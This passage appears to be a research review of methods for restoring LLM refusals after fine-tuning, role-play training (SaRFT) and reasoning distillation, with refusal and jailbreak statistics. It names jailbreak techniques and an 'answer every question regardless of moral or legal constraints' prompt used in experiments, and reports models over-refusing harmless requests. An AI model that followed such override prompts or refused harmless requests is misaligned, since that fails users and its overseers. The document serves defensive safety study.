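Zhao and colleagues did not test SafePatching on models above 8 billion parameters or in specialized fields such as medicine. The method also needs harmful questions with harmful answers. In the main experiments, the researchers got these by jailbreaking the models, so a developer would need a good collection of working attacks before patching a model.

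### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the new data is harmless. This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Some methods try to preserve safety during training, while others restore it afterward.

An early restoration method, RESTA, also uses task arithmetic. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, train a safety-trained model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers and subtract the result from the original:

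δ = θ_safe − θ_harmful

This calculation is the same as the one for SafePatching's over-refusal patch, with the sign reversed. They then add half of δ to the fine-tuned model. In some versions they also apply DARE to the fine-tuning changes, but they use p for the share dropped, while Zhao and colleagues use it for the share kept.

Bhardwaj and his co-authors fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on instructions in three languages, on code and on math. After full fine-tuning, RESTA cut unsafe answers from 9.2% to 1.5%, with an average loss in task performance of 0.47%. When they trained only a small set of added weights, RESTA cut unsafe answers from 18.6% to 5.1%, with an average loss of 2.41%.

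RESTA is the only restoration method that Zhao and colleagues compared with SafePatching. On Llama-2, it raised attack success on seen prompts from 24.00% to 39.75% and XSTest refusals from 8.00% to 66.33%. But Bhardwaj and colleagues designed RESTA to restore refusals of direct harmful questions after fine-tuning, not to protect a released model from jailbreaks, so the comparison can't show which method would better repair a fine-tuned model.

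In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue that RESTA's δ also contains changes that damage ordinary skills. They run the safety-trained model on 128 harmful questions paired with refusals and find the main directions in which its layer outputs vary. They then use a projection matrix P to keep only the part of δ that lies in those directions, and add αPδ to the fine-tuned model.

In one test, after fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 4% of AdvBench requests and sorted questions by topic with 63% accuracy. RESTA raised refusals to 33% but cut accuracy to 25%. LSSF raised refusals to 100%, with accuracy at 64%.

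Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, use a much simpler repair. They fine-tune the damaged model for ten passes on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 95.5% of harmful prompts, and the repair reduced this to zero. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 98.8% to 10.0%, slightly below the original model's 12.1%. Performance barely changed in tests that included ordinary tasks.

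They explain this by showing that different refusal examples push the weights in similar directions, so one example can replace many. But in a variant that added the correction directly to the weights, a strength above 1.2 made the model reject harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues report that one example is enough even after training on 1,000 harmful ones. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *TRACE*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three harmful datasets of different sizes and measured the share of safe answers to harmful questions.

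| Repair | 100 harmful examples, % safe | 500 harmful examples, % safe | 1,000 harmful examples, % safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| RESTA | 99 | 15 | 8 |
| One example | 100 | 67 | 13 |
| TRACE | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two groups used different training data and test questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, the results cast serious doubt on the claim that one example can repair any amount of harmful fine-tuning.

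TRACE prepares a patch before any customer fine-tunes the model. It first trains the model on a batch of harmful and ordinary data, which makes it a little less safe. Then it freezes the model and trains a small add-on to restore refusals while preserving ordinary answers. It repeats these two steps so that the add-on learns to repair damage at many stages. When Li and colleagues trained the add-on only on the final damaged model, 9% of answers were safe.

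The company can then add the same patch to every customer's version of that model. The preparation took about 21 minutes and each repair took 0.41 seconds, compared with 6.71 seconds for RESTA. When customers' data mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task, at least 94% of answers were safe on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired models' accuracy.

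Li and colleagues leave over-refusal to future work. They train the patch on ordinary tasks and clearly harmful requests, so it may not learn to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that look dangerous. SafePatching has better evidence on over-refusal, but the LSSF, one-example and TRACE papers don't include it in their comparisons.

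## Adding role-play or reasoning without losing safety

Methods such as RESTA restore refusals after fine-tuning has weakened them. Zhao has also studied fine-tuning itself, in two cases where a model gained a skill and then refused fewer harmful requests. The skills were playing a character, which is the subject of the SaRFT paper, and reasoning at length before answering.

### How playing a character weakens refusals

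Developers can make a chatbot play a character by fine-tuning it on questions with answers in that character's voice. RoleBench has such data in English for 95 characters. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each character. They scored role-play with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The average score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, but refusals on AdvBench fell from 98.46% to 74.78%.

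In a closer study of ten characters (four mostly good, four mostly bad and two mixed), the models trained to play villains lost the most safety. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful prompts, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The one trained as Stephen Hawking still refused 88.9%. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible, since a model trained to talk like a murderer is learning to imitate someone who would rarely refuse a harmful request.

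### How SaRFT works

SaRFT (Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning) looks for the training examples most likely to weaken safety and limits how much they can change the model. It needs no extra safety data.

The developer first writes two system prompts, which are instructions given to the model before a conversation. The role prompt describes the character and tells the model to imitate it. The unsafe prompt has the same description but also tells the model to answer every question, regardless of moral or legal constraints. On Llama-3, the unsafe prompt alone cut the refusal rate on BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests, from 91.40% to 63.30%.

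SaRFT then gives two scores to each training example, a question x with an answer y:

s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref(y | x) is the original model's probability of the answer with no system prompt. The other two are the same model's probabilities under the role prompt and the unsafe prompt. SaRFT flags the example as "harmful" if s_unsafe is higher than s_role.

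Suppose one of Gaston's training answers is a boast about beating up a rival. The original model gives it a probability of 0.001, the role prompt raises this to 0.004, and the unsafe prompt raises it to 0.010. With natural logarithms, s_role is log 4, or about 1.39, and s_unsafe is log 10, or about 2.30, so SaRFT flags the answer. If the unsafe prompt had raised the probability to only 0.002, s_unsafe would be about 0.69 and SaRFT would not flag it.

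The scores come from a result in reinforcement learning. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward r while penalizing its KL divergence from the original, a measure of how far its output probabilities have moved. The best possible model under this rule satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) is a factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. The log ratio therefore acts as an "implicit reward". It indicates what a changed model favors, even if nobody ever wrote a reward down.

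This theory supports SaRFT only loosely. Z(x) cancels when comparing two answers to one question under a single reward, but SaRFT compares two rewards for a single answer, and each reward has its own Z(x). The π_ref term does cancel because it appears in both scores, so the test reduces to whether the answer is more likely under the unsafe prompt than under the role prompt.

The prompts also differ in style, since only the role prompt tells the model not to be wordy, formal or polite. SaRFT may therefore flag some answers because they are stiff rather than dangerous. That could explain why Hawking's flagged examples showed fewer signs of his character than the others did. SaRFT flagged 19.67% of his examples and 41.27% of Gaston's.

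Finally, the developer trains the model on all the examples, flagged or not, with the loss

L = L_CE + λL_KL

L_CE is the usual loss for imitating the training answers. L_KL is computed only on the flagged examples and grows as the model's probabilities for them move away from the original model's. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its original behavior on those examples, so a developer would raise λ if refusals fell and lower it if role-play suffered.

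Zhao and colleagues chose λ separately for each character and model. For the runs that trained all the weights, they list λ as zero for four of the ten characters on Llama-3 and seven on Gemma-2. Unless the table rounds small values, SaRFT was the same as ordinary training for those characters.

### What SaRFT preserves

The table gives averages over the ten characters. The harmful requests come from three collections, and the jailbreaks are AIM, AutoDAN, Cipher, GCG and CodeChameleon, which hides a request inside a programming task.

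| Model and training | Role-play score | Harmful requests refused, % | Jailbreaks refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 21.50 | 95.06 | 78.80 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary training | 26.62 | 72.97 | 46.10 |
| Llama-3-8B, SaRFT | 26.91 | 87.08 | 62.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 18.84 | 94.31 | 45.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | 26.44 | 81.31 | 47.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SaRFT | 26.33 | 91.98 | 54.54 |
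| Gemma-2-9B, original | 19.91 | 98.10 | 30.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary training | 28.58 | 91.44 | 35.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SaRFT | 28.69 | 95.15 | 39.46 |

SaRFT matched ordinary training on role-play and regained more than half of the lost refusals on every model. Adding ROSE to the ordinarily trained Llama-3 restored more refusals (94.48%) but cut the role-play score to 23.67.

Most of SaRFT's gain on plain harmful requests comes from the penalty, not from how it selects examples. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same penalty to randomly chosen examples, Llama-3 refused 82.86% of these requests, which achieves about 70% of SaRFT's improvement from 72.97% to 87.08%. Even when they penalized only examples that SaRFT had not flagged, the model refused 82.26%.

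Selection mattered much more for jailbreaks. Llama-3 refused 46.42% of jailbreaks when the examples were selected at random and 62.48% with SaRFT. The random result was almost the same as after ordinary training. Random selection also lowered the role-play score to 25.64. Two earlier selection methods, SEAL and Bi-Selection, came close to SaRFT on jailbreaks, with 58.40% and 59.10%, but both need separate safety data.

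Surprisingly, Qwen and Gemma refused more jailbreaks after ordinary role-play training than before. On Gemma, the whole increase comes from Cipher, where refusals rose from 25.0% to 77.5%. Across the other four attacks, its average refusal rate fell from 31.75% to 23.05%, and SaRFT brought it back only to 27.45%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trained models had become worse at reading encoded text. But a model that can't decode a request should produce nonsense, which doesn't count as a refusal. The explanation works only if models that couldn't decode the requests tended to decline them, or if GPT-4o misclassified their nonsense as refusals.

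The researchers also tried SaRFT with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Llama-3 then refused 93.55% of harmful requests, and its role-play score was 26.38, only half a point below full training with SaRFT. LoRA looks like the better choice for a developer who cares most about safety.

The refusal rate can miss safe answers, as one example printed in the paper shows. When asked what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink, the original model warned that it could kill her. The ordinarily trained Gaston joked about it, while SaRFT's Gaston mocked the idea but warned that it was extremely dangerous. Both warnings are safe answers, but neither is a refusal. The study also doesn't test over-refusal or general skills such as arithmetic, so it can't show whether SaRFT preserves those skills.

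### What reasoning training costs

Developers can make a reasoning model by fine-tuning a chat model on a stronger model's chains of thought, which is called distillation. They can also use large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues compared four distilled models with the chat models they came from. StrongReject contains undisguised harmful requests, and WildJailbreak contains disguised ones. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as writing more than 400 words, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

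| Distilled model | StrongReject refused, % | WildJailbreak refused, % | IFEval, % | MMLU-Pro, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.21 → 37.29 | 10.70 → 12.45 | 67.84 → 34.20 | 54.44 → 39.04 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.00 → 46.04 | 13.30 → 5.80 | 77.26 → 54.16 | 67.07 → 58.13 |
| s1.1-32B | 95.00 → 49.38 | 13.30 → 4.90 | 77.26 → 37.34 | 67.07 → 43.77 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.63 → 89.17 | 19.50 → 28.25 | 89.83 → 76.89 | 70.54 → 71.57 |

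Three of the four models lost about half or more of their refusals on StrongReject. The chat models had refused so few WildJailbreak prompts that their refusal rates could not fall much. The paper's introduction gives the fall in s1.1's IFEval score as 47.38%, but the figures in its table work out to 51.7%.

Some instruction-following failures were minor. When a user specified the exact closing sentence, R1-Distill-Llama-70B planned the content well but added the word "the" to that sentence.

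The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge the chains of thought on WildJailbreak. R1-Distill-Llama-70B produced unsafe thoughts in 80.35% of cases and unsafe answers in 71.75%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, produced unsafe thoughts in 91.45% and unsafe answers in 89.35%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that unsafe thoughts are the main cause of unsafe answers.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Their instructions to GPT-4o define unsafe reasoning broadly enough to include flawed logic or a failure to consider ethics. They also seem to count every answer that isn't a refusal as unsafe, since the share of safe answers equals the refusal rate. And QwQ still gave unsafe answers after 64% of its safe chains of thought, compared with 92% of its unsafe ones.

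### Skipping or shortening the reasoning

Zhao and colleagues next changed how much the models reasoned, without further training. In "Zero-Thinking", they put the marker that ends the chain of thought right after the user's prompt, so the model answered immediately. In "Less-Thinking", they cut off the chain of thought at points from 10% to 90% of its length. In "Summary-Thinking", GPT-4o condensed the chain of thought, and the model answered from the summary.

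Zero-Thinking had the largest effect on safety.

| Model, normal → Zero-Thinking | StrongReject refused, % | WildJailbreak refused, % | MMLU-Pro, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 37.29 → 79.79 | 12.45 → 14.10 | 39.04 → 15.96 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 46.04 → 88.54 | 5.80 → 9.40 | 58.13 → 44.43 |
| s1.1-32B | 49.38 → 64.79 | 4.90 → 11.15 | 43.77 → 48.38 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.17 → 99.17 | 28.25 → 89.10 | 71.57 → 41.17 |
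| QwQ-32B | 95.00 → 98.33 | 10.65 → 59.65 | 72.94 → 48.24 |

Without its chain of thought, R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused most jailbreaks, far more than the chat model it came from. But its MMLU-Pro score fell by 30 points, and the OpenThinker models and s1.1 still refused very few jailbreaks without theirs. The study doesn't report how many harmless prompts the models refused in this mode, although WildJailbreak includes such prompts.

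Summaries mainly helped with ordinary tasks, but not on every model. They raised s1.1's MMLU-Pro score from 43.77% to 69.61% and its IFEval score from 37.34% to 54.16%, but R1-Distill-Llama-70B did worse on both tests. GPT-4o received the question as well as the reasoning, so it may have corrected some mistakes while summarizing. The mode doesn't reduce computation, because the model has to write its full chain of thought first.

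With Less-Thinking, the best place to stop varied by task. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend "adaptive reasoning", in which a model adjusts how long it thinks to suit the task, but they did not build such a model. They also found that chains of thought were usually longer on prompts where a reasoning model did worse than its chat version. On StrongReject, OpenThinker-32B's chains of thought averaged 2,054 tokens where it did worse and 1,144 where it did better. Longer thinking may not be the cause, since a model that is about to refuse has little to work out.

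### Is the reasoning or the training data to blame?

On StrongReject, skipping the reasoning with Zero-Thinking restored 87% of the safety that OpenThinker-32B had lost and 73% for OpenThinker-7B, but only 34% for s1.1. Some of the loss remained even when the models didn't reason, so reasoning wasn't the only cause. The training must also have changed how they respond to harmful requests in general.

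The training data probably matters too. The OpenThinker models were trained on 114,000 examples of math, science, programming and puzzles. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which lost the least on StrongReject, had 200,000 general examples alongside 600,000 reasoning ones. But the paper doesn't report how many of the general examples were refusals, and the model is also much larger than the others. The amount of reasoning data can't be the whole explanation, because s1.1 lost almost half of its refusals after training on only 1,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues did not test the effect of refusal examples directly by training one chat model on the same reasoning data with and without them.

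The study also cannot show how much reinforcement learning reduces safety, because the developers of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had released no intermediate versions to compare them with. The two models refused 95.00% and 95.62% of StrongReject prompts, about as many as the chat models did. However, QwQ resisted jailbreaks much better under Zero-Thinking, which suggests that some jailbreaks succeed because of its reasoning.

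Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of safety more firmly to the reasoning. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, they found that three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became less safe only when the chain of thought was on. This agrees with the result for R1-Distill-Llama-70B but not with those for OpenThinker and s1.1, so the finding may hold only for some kinds of distillation.

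The method of distillation can greatly affect other abilities. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) compared models derived from the same base model by different methods. R1 distillation cut one model's adversarial robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6, while another method, IDA, reduced it only moderately. Their test measures whether small changes in wording mislead the model on language tasks, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

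### Newer reasoning models

All the models in Zhao's study date from early 2025 or before. Many later models let the user turn thinking on or off, so the same model can be compared with and without it. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 52.0% with thinking and 75.6% without it. For Pangu-7B, the scores were 75.0% and 99.8%.

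In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models and found more mixed results. The table shows how often four of these models produced unsafe content on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Model | No thinking, % | Thinking: unsafe answers, % | Thinking: unsafe answers or thoughts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79 | 11.48 | 15.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03 | 13.30 | 21.88 |
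| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47 | 9.25 | 15.43 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92 | 9.12 | 12.31 |

Li and colleagues use the last column as their main measure, which makes reasoning look less safe than the answers alone would. Judged only by their answers, the three Qwen3 models were still less safe when they reasoned, but GLM-4.5-Air was safer.

Against a wide range of jailbreaks, thinking made OpenAI's GPT-OSS models safer, although it again made the Qwen3 models less safe. The three safest of the 32 models were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. So newer reasoning models don't all lose safety in the way Zhao and colleagues found, and a developer can train a model to reason and still refuse reliably.

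After R1 distillation, one attack's success rate on AdvBench against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. The small safety loss that Zhao and colleagues measured for R1-Distill-Llama-70B on plain requests may therefore understate how much distillation weakened the model's safety.

*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that models with a thinking switch still reason a little when it is off, so comparisons between the two modes may understate the effect of reasoning. These comparisons also use open models that are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

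Scores for some more capable models are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of reasoning. In the tests by Deniz and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks and Claude 4.5 scored 98.5, compared with 51.8 for DeepSeek-R1. Both also refused harmless prompts more often than DeepSeek-R1 did.

### Restoring refusals in reasoning models

Zhao and colleagues suggest two remedies for distilled models: more varied training data, and continual-learning methods such as SAPT, which Zhao designed earlier. He doesn't appear to have published a test of either remedy or a follow-up to SaRFT, but other researchers have worked on the problem.

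The simplest fix is to fine-tune the reasoning model on short, standard refusals. An early version, DirectRefusal, restored refusals but could greatly weaken reasoning, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026). *ThinkSafe* (2026) instead has the model write its own safety examples, following an instruction to refuse. This kept its reasoning intact, whereas examples written by a model from another family consistently weakened it. The result fits the idea behind SaRFT's penalty, that a model loses less when its training stays close to what it would have written anyway.

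Chen and colleagues try to make the model decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason. They train a small classifier to copy the decisions of a safe model, such as the same reasoning model with its chain of thought turned off. They then fine-tune the reasoning model so that its activations at the end of the prompt predict those decisions. They also train it to refuse harmful prompts directly and to reason about harmless ones. The classifier isn't needed after training. On Qwen3-8B, the share of StrongReject prompts that the model failed to refuse fell from 26.4% to 4.5%, and they report that its reasoning stayed about as good as before.

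An early decision may not be enough when the harmful purpose becomes clear only through reasoning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by scattering the pieces of a harmful request through a long text. Both versions responded safely every time the request appeared directly. When they had to put the pieces together, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe.
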